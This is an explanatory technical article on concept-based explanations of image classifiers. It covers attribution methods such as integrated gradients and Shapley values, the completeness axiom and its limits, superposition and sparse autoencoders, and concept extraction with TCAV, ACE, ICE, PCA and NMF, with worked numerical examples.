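# Concepts as multi-dimensional subspaces of neural network features, and the completeness of their attributions

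## Hidden features, concepts and attributions

Concept-based explanation is a branch of explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people. Its methods explain a prediction through properties of the input that a person could name, such as a texture, a shape or a part of an object. For example, the presence of wheels may help to explain why a classifier labels a photograph as a vehicle. To find such properties, researchers divide the numbers that a neural network computes between input and output into parts. A concept is one such part that serves as a single unit of explanation, whether or not a person would recognise what it represents.

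### From pixels to a class score

Each layer of a neural network turns one list of numbers into another. Each number a layer produces is an activation, and the unit that produces it is a neuron. A network f can be split in two after any layer. In *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) write this split as f = g∘h, or f(x) = g(h(x)). The feature extractor h maps an input x to the activations at the chosen layer, and the head g maps those activations to the prediction.

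ResNet-50, an image classifier introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), is a good example. It takes a 224 by 224 pixel image and scores it against 1,000 classes. Its last convolutional stage outputs a 7 by 7 grid of locations with 2,048 channels, so each of the 49 locations has 2,048 activations, one per channel. If we cut the network there, the list of activations at one location is a feature vector, written φ. Each location corresponds to a patch of about 32 by 32 pixels, but its activations also depend on pixels outside that patch. The stage ends in a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so no entry of φ is negative.

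The head is short. It averages the 49 feature vectors into a single one, a step known as average pooling, and passes the result to a linear layer. For each class that layer has a list of 2,048 weights, w, and one extra number, the bias b. It computes

logit = w·φ + b,

where the dot product w·φ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The logit is the raw score of the class. A final operation, the softmax, turns the 1,000 logits into probabilities. Up to the logit this head is linear, which makes it unusually easy to take apart. If the cut comes at an earlier layer, g contains further non-linear layers and no single list of weights describes it.

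For example, suppose two locations have the three-channel feature vectors (1, 0, 2) and (3, 2, 0), and the class weights are (2, −1, 0.5). The average feature vector is (2, 1, 1), so w·φ = 4 − 1 + 0.5 = 3.5. Each cell below shows how much one channel at one location adds to this sum, after dividing by two for the average.

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
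| Location 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Location 2 | 3 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | −1 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

### What an attribution is, and what heatmaps leave out

An attribution is a number that measures how much one input or one concept contributed to one prediction. In the table, the row totals are attributions to places in the image, and the column totals are attributions to channels. Each set sums to the score, 3.5, because both add up the same six products in a different order.

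Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, displayed the row totals as an image. Their class activation map shows each grid location's share of the class score. The map is enlarged to the size of the input image to show which regions raised the score. For a hen, this is mostly the head. They set the bias to zero because it had little to no effect on accuracy, so the map adds up to the whole score.

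Scores for single pixels are harder to compute, because a pixel affects the logit only through h, which is far from linear. Integrated gradients, the method of *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), starts from a baseline input such as a black image. It follows a straight line from the baseline to the real image and adds up the output's sensitivity to each pixel along the way. The scores are usually shown as a heatmap.

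Heatmaps locate the evidence for a prediction but leave the reader to guess what that evidence was. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) uses the Northern Flicker, a woodpecker, as an example. The heatmap marks the bird's head, especially a black eye and a red stripe, but doesn't show whether the colour, the shape or both mattered. Heatmaps for other birds also almost always mark the head or upper body.

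Heatmaps are even less helpful when the question concerns many images at once. In VGG-16, another image classifier, the heatmap for a photograph of a safe highlighted a horizontal band containing a watermark. Achtibat and colleagues traced the band to a few channels, then searched for other images in which the same channels mattered. Channel 361 helped the model correctly predict whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers, because many photographs of those objects carry similar white lettering. Someone reading the heatmaps one by one would have to spot faint lettering in each and then guess that a single internal pattern connects them.

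Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, argue that it is unreasonable to ask users to assemble concepts in their heads from separate heatmaps. People who do this are prone to confirmation bias, and nothing ties the imagined concept to what the model computes. *CRAFT* (2022), which presents another concept method, raises the same worry and adds that heatmaps that look helpful are sometimes incorrect.

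There is some evidence that concept explanations help people judge what influenced a prediction. Achtibat and colleagues trained two classifiers, one of which relied on a thick black border around the image, and asked people to judge from explanations whether the border had influenced a prediction. Some participants saw integrated-gradients heatmaps, while others saw the output of the group's own method, which computes a separate heatmap for each important channel and shows example images in which that channel mattered most. When the border had influenced the prediction, participants with the concept explanations recognised this 89.1% of the time, compared with 53.7% for integrated gradients and 50% for guessing. When it had not, they were right 72.6% of the time, compared with 49.7% for integrated gradients. The integrated-gradients group was nevertheless the most confident, at about 77%,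 and participants rated the concept explanations the least clear. The task was also narrow, because participants knew which artefact to look for, and finding an unknown one is harder and more useful.

In that study, each concept was a single channel. The weakness of this choice is that one channel can respond to unrelated things. Channel 361, for example, responds to white lettering, a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web. If single channels are the wrong parts to use, we need terms for the other parts of feature space.

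### Directions and subspaces

If the feature vector had only two entries, it would be a point on graph paper, or the arrow from the origin to that point, and each axis would be one neuron. A direction is a line through the origin at any angle, so the two axes are only two of infinitely many directions.

A vector with three entries can be pictured as an arrow from the origin, placed at one corner of a room. A subspace is everything one can reach by adding multiples of some set of directions, and its dimension is the number of independent directions in that set. A line through the corner is a one-dimensional subspace, and the floor, extended without end, is a two-dimensional one. A basis is a set of vectors that combine into each member of the subspace in exactly one way. The two floor edges that meet at the corner form a basis of the floor, as do any two other arrows along the floor that start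 at the corner and don't lie on one line.

Two vectors are orthogonal if they meet at a right angle, in which case their dot product is zero. The orthogonal complement of a subspace is the set of all vectors orthogonal to every vector in it. The floor's complement is the vertical line through the corner. Projecting a vector onto a subspace means finding the nearest point in the subspace. A lamp at (3, 2, 4) projects onto the floor at (3, 2, 0), directly beneath it, and the remainder, (0, 0, 4), lies in the complement. The same holds in the 2,048 dimensions of ResNet-50, where a subspace of dimension five has a complement of dimension 2,043.

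Projections onto directions that are not orthogonal may not add up to the original vector. For example, φ = (3, 2) can be written in exactly one way as a combination of the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1), which is 1·(1, 0) + 2·(1, 1) = (1, 0) + (2, 2). But projecting φ onto each vector's line separately gives (3, 0) and (2.5, 2.5), which add up to (5.5, 2.5). Because the lines are not orthogonal, the two projections count some of φ twice. The first vector's share of φ also depends on the other vector in the basis. If (0, 1) replaces (1, 1), the first vector's share grows from (1, 0) to (3, 0), although neither φ nor the first vector has changed.

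Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argue in *Toy Models of Superposition* that whether the neuron axes are special among these directions depends on the layer. A ReLU acts on each entry separately, which distinguishes the axes from other directions and makes meaningful properties more likely to align with them. Word embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside a language model, involve no such operation. Applying an invertible linear transformation to all of them and undoing it in the next layer's weights would change the axes but not the model's output.

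Features may not align with individual neurons even where they have an incentive to. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two properties that lie along two neuron axes until a rotation turns both by 45°. Each neuron then responds to both properties, which makes it polysemantic, meaning that it has several meanings. The two directions are still at right angles and no information is lost, so someone who inspects directions instead of neurons would recover both properties.

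### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

In superposition, a harder case than rotation, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, in directions that overlap. (A "feature" here is a property of the input, such as "mentions a dog", not an entry of the feature vector.) A plane has room for only two orthogonal directions, so a third must overlap with at least one of them. A reading along one direction then picks up some of the others, which Elhage and colleagues call interference. They trained small networks on artificial data and found that a two-dimensional layer kept only the two most important of five features when features were often active, but stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon, when features were rarely active. Shi and colleagues work through an example with three unit-length directions at 120° to one another. If only the first feature is active, with value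 1, the dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU removes the two negative readings. If all three features are equally active, their vectors sum to zero, and no method can distinguish that input from one with no active features. Superposition therefore works only if features are seldom active together. Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that it was "very unclear" what to generalise from their toy models to real networks.

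A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network trained to recover such features. Its encoder E turns a feature vector φ into a much longer list of coefficients, and its decoder D rebuilds φ from them as a weighted sum of learned directions, the dictionary. In the form given by *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025), training minimises the average of ‖φ − D(E(φ))‖² + λ‖E(φ)‖₁. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty, a constant λ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which pushes most coefficients to zero. *Position* (2025) describes a variant that drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest coefficients. The technique spread through work on language models, and *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applied it to image models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that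 reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together in the data. Good evaluation scores may also be misleading. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

### Shape and sum

The basic sparse autoencoder represents each concept as one direction. The first of two main questions in this subject is whether that is the right way to represent a concept. Vielhaben and colleagues order the linear options from the most constrained to the most general: a single neuron; one of a set of orthogonal directions, as in principal component analysis (PCA); a direction at any angle to the others, as in non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF); and a subspace of several dimensions, also at any angle to the others.

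Achtibat and colleagues found four channels in VGG-16 that all respond to buttons or keys. For the class "remote control", the two channels for round buttons raise the score and the channel for keyboard keys lowers it. For "laptop", the signs are nearly reversed. A single "button" direction would combine the four channels in one fixed proportion and lose this difference, whereas a four-dimensional subspace keeps it. But a larger subspace also captures more of the network's features, whatever they represent. In the extreme case, the concept is the whole feature space, which covers every prediction without explaining any of them.

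The other question is whether the concepts' contributions add up to the prediction, a property called completeness. With a linear head, they do if the parts of φ add up to φ, because the parts' dot products with w then add up to w·φ. Projecting φ onto each concept separately can break this, because the projections may not add up to φ. Take φ = (3, 2) again with weights (1, 1), so that the score before the bias is 5. The parts (1, 0) and (2, 2) contribute 1 and 4, which add up to 5, but the separate projections (3, 0) and (2.5, 2.5) contribute 3 and 5, which add up to 8. Gaps can also arise because the concepts leave part of φ uncovered or because the head is not linear, and Kůr and colleagues derive limits on how large such gaps can get. A correct sum does not settle the question of shape, since the plain neuron axes split the same φ into (3, 0) and (0, 2), whose contributions of 3 and 2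 also add up to 5.

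## The completeness axiom

Let f be the function to be explained, such as a network's score for one class, and let a_i be the attribution of entry x_i of an input x with d entries. An attribution method is complete relative to a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of information, if for every input x

a₁ + a₂ + … + a_d = f(x) − f(x′).

The scores then divide up the difference between two predictions. In the earlier example, the channel totals of 4, −1 and 0.5 are complete when the baseline is the zero vector. At zero, w·φ + b equals the bias b, so the totals add up to the logit minus b.

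### Where the axiom comes from

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan named the axiom in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, but the requirement is older. Economists who divide the cost of a joint project among its participants want the shares to add up to the cost, and they call this efficiency, as *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) explains. Lloyd Shapley's 1953 rule for dividing a coalition's profit among its members has the same property. Lundberg and Lee (2017) applied Shapley's rule to machine-learning models in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* and called the property local accuracy. They write it as f(x) = a₀ + a₁ + … + a_d, where a₀, the prediction when every variable is missing, corresponds to f(x′).

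Sundararajan, Taly and Yan treat implementation invariance and sensitivity, rather than completeness, as the two fundamental axioms. Implementation invariance requires that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions. Sensitivity requires that if the input and the baseline differ in one variable and the predictions differ, that variable gets a non-zero score. Plain gradients, which measure how fast the output changes at the input, violate sensitivity. For example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. With baseline 0 and input 2, the prediction rises by 1, so a complete method must give x a score of 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero.

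### Integrated gradients

Written as a formula, the score that integrated gradients give variable i for the straight walk from x′ to x is

a_i = (x_i − x_i′) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

The integral is the average slope of f with respect to x_i along the line, and the factor in front is the distance x_i moves. Butler, Feng and Djurić (2024), in *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes*, point out that the average slope plays the same role as a weight in a linear model. The proof of completeness has three steps.

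1. Let g(t) = f(x′ + t(x − x′)) be the prediction after a fraction t of the walk, so that g(0) = f(x′) and g(1) = f(x).
2. By the chain rule, g′(t) is the sum over i of (x_i − x_i′) · ∂f/∂x_i, with each derivative taken at the current point.
3. Integrate both sides from 0 to 1. The right side becomes a₁ + … + a_d. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the left side is g(1) − g(0) = f(x) − f(x′).

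The second step needs the derivatives to exist along the line. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* claims the result for any function that is differentiable almost everywhere, which is a little too general. For example, max(x₁, x₂) is differentiable except where x₁ = x₂, but the whole line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) lies where x₁ = x₂. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, credit Lerma and Lucas with showing that the claim is false. They state that the result holds if f has bounded slope and is differentiable at almost every point of the line.

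### Shapley values

Shapley values switch variables on one at a time. Let v(S) be the prediction when the variables in the set S have their values from x and all others have their values from x′. Pick an ordering of the variables, switch them on in that order, and credit each with the change in the prediction when its turn comes. With three variables in the order 1, 2, 3 the credits are

[v(1) − v(∅)] + [v(1,2) − v(1)] + [v(1,2,3) − v(1,2)].

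Every term in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum collapses to v(1,2,3) − v(∅), which is f(x) − f(x′). This is a telescoping sum, and it works for any ordering. The Shapley value of a variable is its average credit over all orderings:

a_i = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. Each ordering gives the same total, so the average does too.

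This takes a lot of computation. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 variables and 10,000! orderings, and even a single ordering takes 10,000 runs of the network. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* reports that integrated gradients takes 20 to 300 gradient computations.

### Two complete answers for one function

For example, the function f = x₁²x₂ gives a prediction of 12 at the input (2, 3) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0).

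For integrated gradients, the point after a fraction t of the walk is (2t, 3t). The derivative with respect to x₁ is 2x₁x₂ = 12t², whose integral is 4, so x₁ gets 2 · 4 = 8. The derivative with respect to x₂ is x₁² = 4t², whose integral is 4/3, so x₂ gets 3 · 4/3 = 4.

Shapley values average each variable's contribution over the two possible orderings. If x₁ is added first, the output stays at 0, because f(2, 0) = 0, and x₂ then contributes all 12. If x₂ is added first, x₁ contributes all 12. Each variable therefore gets an average of 6.

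A third method, gradient-times-input, multiplies each variable by the slope at the input itself. The slopes at (2, 3) are 12 and 4, so the scores are 24 and 12.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated gradients | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Shapley values | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Gradient-times-input | 24 | 12 | 36 |

Gradient-times-input overshoots because the function gets steeper along the way and the method applies the final slope to the whole distance. The other two are complete and still disagree on whether x₁ mattered more than x₂. Completeness is a single equation, and with d variables it leaves d − 1 numbers free. A method that handed all 12 to x₁ would pass. So would any set of scores with a non-zero sum after multiplication by the right constant. (Dividing gradient-times-input by 3 even gives exactly the integrated gradients here, because doubling both inputs always multiplies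 this f by 2³.)

Each complete method comes with a proof that it is the only one satisfying some further axioms. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan argue that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable variables alike. Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive scores that satisfy local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Missingness requires an absent variable to score zero. Consistency requires that a variable's score not fall if the model changes so that switching the variable on raises the output by at least as much as before, whatever the other variables are.

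Integrated gradients can violate consistency, as replacing f with h = ⅔x₁x₂² shows. Like f, h equals 12 at (2, 3) and 0 at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 3). Shapley values use only these four points, so they stay at 6 and 6. Integrated gradients also depend on the values between these points, and they change from 8 and 4 to 4 and 8. The score of x₁ halves even though the effect of switching it on is the same. Whether that is a defect depends on whether the values in between should count. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* has a similar case, min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with baseline zero. Integrated gradients give the whole 1 to x₁, since x₁ is the smaller variable all along the line, and Shapley values give ½ to each. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective", which seems right.

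### The choice of baseline

The shares also depend on the baseline x′. For the same f = x₁²x₂ and input (2, 3), moving the baseline to (0, 3) leaves the baseline prediction at 0 and the total at 12. But only x₁ now differs between the baseline and the input, so both complete methods give it all 12. With the baseline (2, 0), x₂ gets all 12.

With a black baseline, the factor x_i − x_i′ is zero for every black pixel in an image, so integrated gradients give these pixels a score of zero even if the network recognises the object by its black parts.

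Sundararajan, Taly and Yan recommend a baseline with a score near zero, so that the attributions can be treated as a division of the prediction itself. They add that the baseline should also carry no signal, which a low score doesn't guarantee. Someone could alter a photograph of a microscope imperceptibly until the network's "elephant" score is zero, but with that photograph as the baseline, the attributions for an elephant would contain traces of the microscope. A black image and an image of pure noise both meet the no-signal condition. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) list other common choices, including the average input, random samples from the training data and a blurred copy of the image.

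When the baseline is a set of random samples, the attributions sum to f(x) minus the average prediction over the samples. Shapley values also depend on how the missing variables are filled in. Their values can be drawn independently of the variables already switched on, or restricted to values that plausibly occur with them. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two methods agree only if the variables are independent. Lundberg and Lee used the second method in their definition, but most software uses the first because it is easier to compute.

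We can't avoid all this by requiring the scores to add up to f(x) itself, as Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) show in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*. Suppose f always equals 5. No variable has any effect, so every score should be zero, but the scores would have to add up to 5.

### The case for completeness

The main argument for the axiom is that it gives the scores a unit. If a model predicts an insurance premium, a complete attribution of 40 to the driver's age means that age accounts for 40 units of currency in the difference between the predicted premium and the baseline. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) makes this point when it says that completeness grounds the magnitude and sign of attributions. Gradient-times-input scores can't be read this way in the example above, since x₁ can't have contributed 24 to a prediction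 of 12.

A second argument, made in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022), is that a complete method accounts for the whole change in the output, so each score is a portion of that change. Because the total is fixed, the contribution of a group of variables can be stated as a percentage of it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan studied a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given target. For one molecule, pairs of bonded atoms together accounted for 46% of the score and all other pairs for −3%.

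Completeness is also a useful test of the arithmetic, because software approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps. For f = x₁²x₂, the usual formula with 20 steps gives attributions of 8.6 and 4.3, which total 12.9 instead of 12. With 300 steps, the total is 12.06. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan advise developers to compare the total with f(x) − f(x′) and add steps if the two are too far apart.

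These arguments support having a fixed total, but none of them helps decide whether to divide it into 8 and 4 or 6 and 6. A wrong division of the right total can look as convincing as a correct one.

### What complete attributions can't tell

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that complete attributions can be useless for predicting what would happen if a variable changed a little. People often want to know this. A rejected loan applicant may ask whether a higher credit score would help, and a radiologist may ask whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis.

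The idea is visible with a single variable t. With baseline 0 and input 2, completeness fixes the attribution at f(2) − f(0).

| Function | Attribution | Effect of a small increase at t = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| t/2 | 1 | output rises |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − t) | 1 | no change |
| 2t up to t = 1, then 3 − t | 1 | output falls |
| −t up to t = 1, then t − 2 | 0 | output rises |

Three functions with the same attribution respond differently to a small increase, and the last function responds even though its attribution is zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan used the second function to argue against plain gradients, but its gradient of zero correctly describes the effect of a small change.

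The theorem extends this to many variables. Choose one variable and an interval around its current value, and choose two behaviours of the model on that interval, A and B, such as "rising" and "falling". Someone sees only the attributions and has to guess between A and B by some rule, which may involve chance. Let p_A be the rule's lowest probability of a correct answer among all models that behave like A, and p_B the same for B. Then for every complete and linear method and every rule,

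p_A + p_B ≤ 1.

A coin flip, which ignores the attributions altogether, already reaches ½ + ½ = 1.

"Linear" here means that if the model is a sum of functions of one variable each, a variable's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both satisfy this. The theorem also assumes that the baseline has some probability of lying outside the interval, which is nearly always the case, and that the class of possible models includes functions that follow A or B inside the interval and continue in straight pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this second condition. The proof uses the same reasoning as the table. By completeness and linearity, a variable's score is the value of its function at the input minus the function's average over the baseline. Bending the function outside the interval changes that average without changing the behaviour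 inside, so any local behaviour is compatible with any score.

This is a worst-case result, and networks trained on real data might rarely look like the functions in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues address this with a calculation and an experiment. The calculation uses a simple family of functions, a·xⁿ − x with a drawn from a normal distribution. Under mild conditions on the baseline, the sign of a complete and linear attribution differs from the sign of the slope in at least a quarter of cases. In the experiment, they trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They then used attributions to predict whether raising a variable would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the variable at all. Shapley values and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients and other local methods did much better on some of the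 tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images, so the image results don't count against completeness in particular.

The results for the first question are also weaker than they look. The test took a large positive attribution as a sign that raising the variable would raise the output. But in a linear model with the average input as the baseline, the attribution is the weight times the difference between the variable and its average, so a positive weight gives a negative attribution when the variable is below average. The test would therefore fail on roughly half of all inputs, even though dividing the attribution by the difference recovers the weight exactly. This may be why integrated gradients generally did better with each variable's minimum as the baseline, since the difference is then never negative. The theorem doesn't have this problem, because it covers every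 rule for reading the attributions.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly. To find out whether ten watermark pixels affect the output, a user can change them many times and check whether the output changes. If the output can't change faster than the pixels do, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a 1% effect from a 5% change with over 90% probability and no false alarms. This takes a lot of compute, but it answers the user's question.

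### Are the axioms too strict?

Taimeskhanov and Garreau object to the axioms themselves. Suppose that a method is complete and linear, and that it gives zero to any variable with no effect on the output. If the method also responds smoothly to changes in the model, they show that its scores are

gradient · (x − x′) + remainder,

where the product is entry by entry and the remainder is at most L·d·M/2. L measures how strongly the scores react to changes in the model, d is the number of variables, and M is the largest curvature of f. For a nearly linear model, then, all such methods give nearly the same scores as gradient-times-input, and they may share its known faults, such as a tendency to mark edges in images.

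This bound may be of little use for real networks. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 150,528, so even a slight curvature allows a large remainder. A ReLU network also has kinks, where the curvature isn't defined. Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest smoothing the network and then shrinking the smoothing to nothing, but the curvature at each kink then grows without limit, so the bound no longer constrains the remainder. The x₁²x₂ example suggests the opposite complaint, that the axioms allow too many answers for curved functions.

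Their alternative keeps linearity but gives up completeness. In its simplest form, a variable's score is the average prediction when that variable keeps its value and the others vary uniformly over [0, 1]. For f = x₁²x₂ at (1, 1), the scores are ½ and ⅓, which add up to ⅚, while the prediction is 1. A more serious problem is that a variable can get a nonzero score even when f doesn't depend on it. For f = x₁², the score of x₂ is ⅓, the average of f. These scores are meaningful as average predictions, but they aren't contributions in any ordinary sense.

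Most of these difficulties disappear when f is linear, as the head of ResNet-50 is. Integrated gradients and Shapley values then both give channel i the score w_i(φ_i − φ_i′), and Taimeskhanov and Garreau's remainder is zero. The impossibility theorem doesn't apply, because a linear function has the same slope near the input as further away. The scores still depend on the baseline, but anyone who knows it can recover w_i from the score of any channel that differs from its baseline value, and w_i gives the exact effect of a small change in that channel. For concepts in the last layer, the disputed step is therefore how to divide φ into parts. At earlier layers the head is nonlinear, so the choice between scores of 8 and 4 and scores of 6 and 6 arises again.

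## Concepts as single directions: PCA and NMF

The simplest way to divide φ into parts is to give each concept one direction. With k concepts, the feature vector becomes

φ ≈ s₁p₁ + s₂p₂ + … + s_kp_k,

where p_i is the direction of concept i and the coefficient s_i is the amount of that concept in φ. Because the head is linear, concept i adds s_i(p_i·w) to the logit. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, find such directions by splitting a matrix of feature vectors into two smaller matrices. Their method, ICE, grew out of two earlier ones, TCAV and ACE, which also use single directions but don't produce scores that add up to a prediction.

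### TCAV and ACE

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg et al., 2017) presents TCAV, a method for testing a concept chosen by the user, such as stripes. The user collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, runs both through the network up to some layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept's direction v is perpendicular to the boundary between them. An image counts as positive if moving its activations slightly along v raises the "zebra" logit, and the TCAV score is the fraction of zebra images that are positive. Because any set of photographs yields some direction, even a meaningless one, Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, and accept a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

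A TCAV score is a fraction of images rather than a contribution to a prediction, so there is no total for TCAV scores to match. With a linear head, the slope along v is w·v for every image, so the score can only be 0 or 1.

ACE removes the need for labelled examples. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) took 50 images of a class and cut each one into segments at three resolutions. They resized the segments, ran them through the image classifier Inception-V3, and grouped those with similar activations by k-means clustering, which assigns each point to the nearest of k centres. After they removed outliers, each cluster became a concept with its own TCAV score. For the class "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. Of 50 training images they inspected, 48 contained a jersey. The clusters were also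 coherent. About 30 participants tried to find the odd one out among six images, and they succeeded 99% of the time with ACE's concepts and 97% with concepts labelled by people.

ACE discards outlier segments and describes each remaining segment only by its cluster. Zhang and colleagues object that one can't reconstruct a prediction from such an explanation, so there is no way to measure how much information the explanation has lost. ICE is "invertible" because it can rebuild the feature vectors and pass them to the head.

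### How ICE computes contributions

ICE explains one class at a time.

1. Run n images of the class through the network and stack the feature vectors from all locations as the rows of a matrix V. For ResNet-50, 100 images give 4,900 rows of 2,048 numbers.
2. Choose the number of concepts k and find matrices S and P such that V = SP + U, with the residual U as small as possible. S holds k coefficients for each feature vector. P, the dictionary, has k rows of 2,048 numbers.
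3. Read each row of P as the direction p_i of one concept. To show what it represents, ICE displays the images with the highest average coefficients and highlights the locations where the coefficient is large.
4. For each concept, average its coefficient over the 49 locations of an image and multiply the result by the concept's weight for the class, p_i·w.

For a new image, P stays fixed and ICE fits only the coefficients. If s̄_i is the average coefficient of concept i and ū is the average residual, then

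logit = s̄₁(p₁·w) + … + s̄_k(p_k·w) + ū·w + b.

The weight p_i·w is the slope that TCAV would measure along p_i. At earlier layers, this slope varies from image to image and ICE has to average it, so Zhang and colleagues prefer the last layer.

As Kůr and colleagues point out, the contributions and the bias add up to the logit of the rebuilt feature vector. This logit can differ from the original by ū·w. The difference can be small even when the residuals are large, because the residuals may be nearly orthogonal to w or cancel out across locations. Its size depends on the method ICE uses for the second step, and Zhang and colleagues tried PCA, NMF and k-means.

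### PCA rotates the axes

PCA first centres the data by subtracting the mean feature vector μ from every row. Its first axis is the direction along which the centred vectors vary most. Each further axis is the direction of greatest variance among those orthogonal to all earlier axes. With all 2,048 axes, PCA only rotates the coordinate system, so it can rebuild every vector exactly. Keeping only the first k axes gives k concepts.

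For example, take two channels, class weights w = (2, 1), a bias of zero and the two training vectors (3, 1) and (1, 3). Without centring, the axes point along (1, 1) and (1, −1). The vector φ = (3, 1) has a logit of 7 and equals 2·(1, 1) + 1·(1, −1). The weights of the two concepts are w·(1, 1) = 3 and w·(1, −1) = 1, so they contribute 6 and 1, which add up to 7. If we drop the second axis, the rebuilt vector is (2, 2), the contributions add up to 6, and there is a gap of 1. (PCA normally scales its axes to length one. This changes the coefficients and the weights but not their products.)

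With centring, the mean is (2, 2) and both training vectors differ from it only along (1, −1). That axis still contributes 1 to the logit of (3, 1), but the other 6 now come from a constant term, w·μ, which is the same for every input. The concepts' contributions are then complete relative to the mean feature vector instead of the zero vector. Since ICE uses images from a single class, w·μ + b is the average logit of that class over those images, and the concepts explain only how an image's logit differs from this average. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a dog's head, which adds no variance if it is in every image of a dog, so PCA may miss it.

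PCA also orders its axes independently of w. Suppose another class has the weights (1, −1). Its score for φ = (3, 1) is 2, and the axis (1, 1) contributes nothing to it. Dropping the second axis would therefore remove this class's whole score, although it removed only a seventh of the first class's logit.

PCA requires its axes to be orthogonal, although the directions of related concepts may not be. Kim and colleagues found that concepts such as brown hair and black hair often have directions that are far from orthogonal, and Vielhaben and colleagues note that training generally does nothing to keep the directions for an animal's parts orthogonal. PCA also allows negative coefficients. The second training vector, (1, 3), equals 2·(1, 1) − 1·(1, −1), and it is hard to say what it means for an image to contain −1 of a concept. Rebuilt vectors may also have negative entries, which a ReLU never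 produces.

### NMF adds non-negative parts

NMF requires every entry of S and P to be zero or positive. Concepts can therefore add to one another but not cancel, which encourages directions that correspond to parts of an object. These directions need not be orthogonal. NMF is not a rotation, and it generally reconstructs feature vectors only approximately.

If w is still (2, 1) and NMF has found the parts (1, 0) and (1, 1), the weights of those parts are 2 and 3. The vector φ = (3, 1) equals 2·(1, 0) + 1·(1, 1), and the contributions of 4 and 3 add up to the logit of 7. But φ = (1, 2), with a logit of 4, would need the coefficients −1 and 2. NMF doesn't allow negative coefficients, so it approximates φ by the nearest vector it can reach, (1.5, 1.5), with coefficients 0 and 1.5. The contributions are then 0 and 4.5, which add up to 0.5 more than the logit.

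| Concepts | φ | Logit | Contributions | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1) and (1, −1), uncentred PCA | (3, 1) | 7 | 6 and 1 | 7 |
| (1, 1) only | (3, 1) | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 1), NMF | (3, 1) | 7 | 4 and 3 | 7 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 1), NMF | (1, 2) | 4 | 0 and 4.5 | 4.5 |

In the last row, the two parts span the whole plane, so the gap comes entirely from the ban on negative coefficients. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) calls the set of all combinations of a dictionary's vectors with non-negative coefficients a concept cone. Here the cone is the wedge between (1, 0) and (1, 1), and (1, 2) lies outside it.

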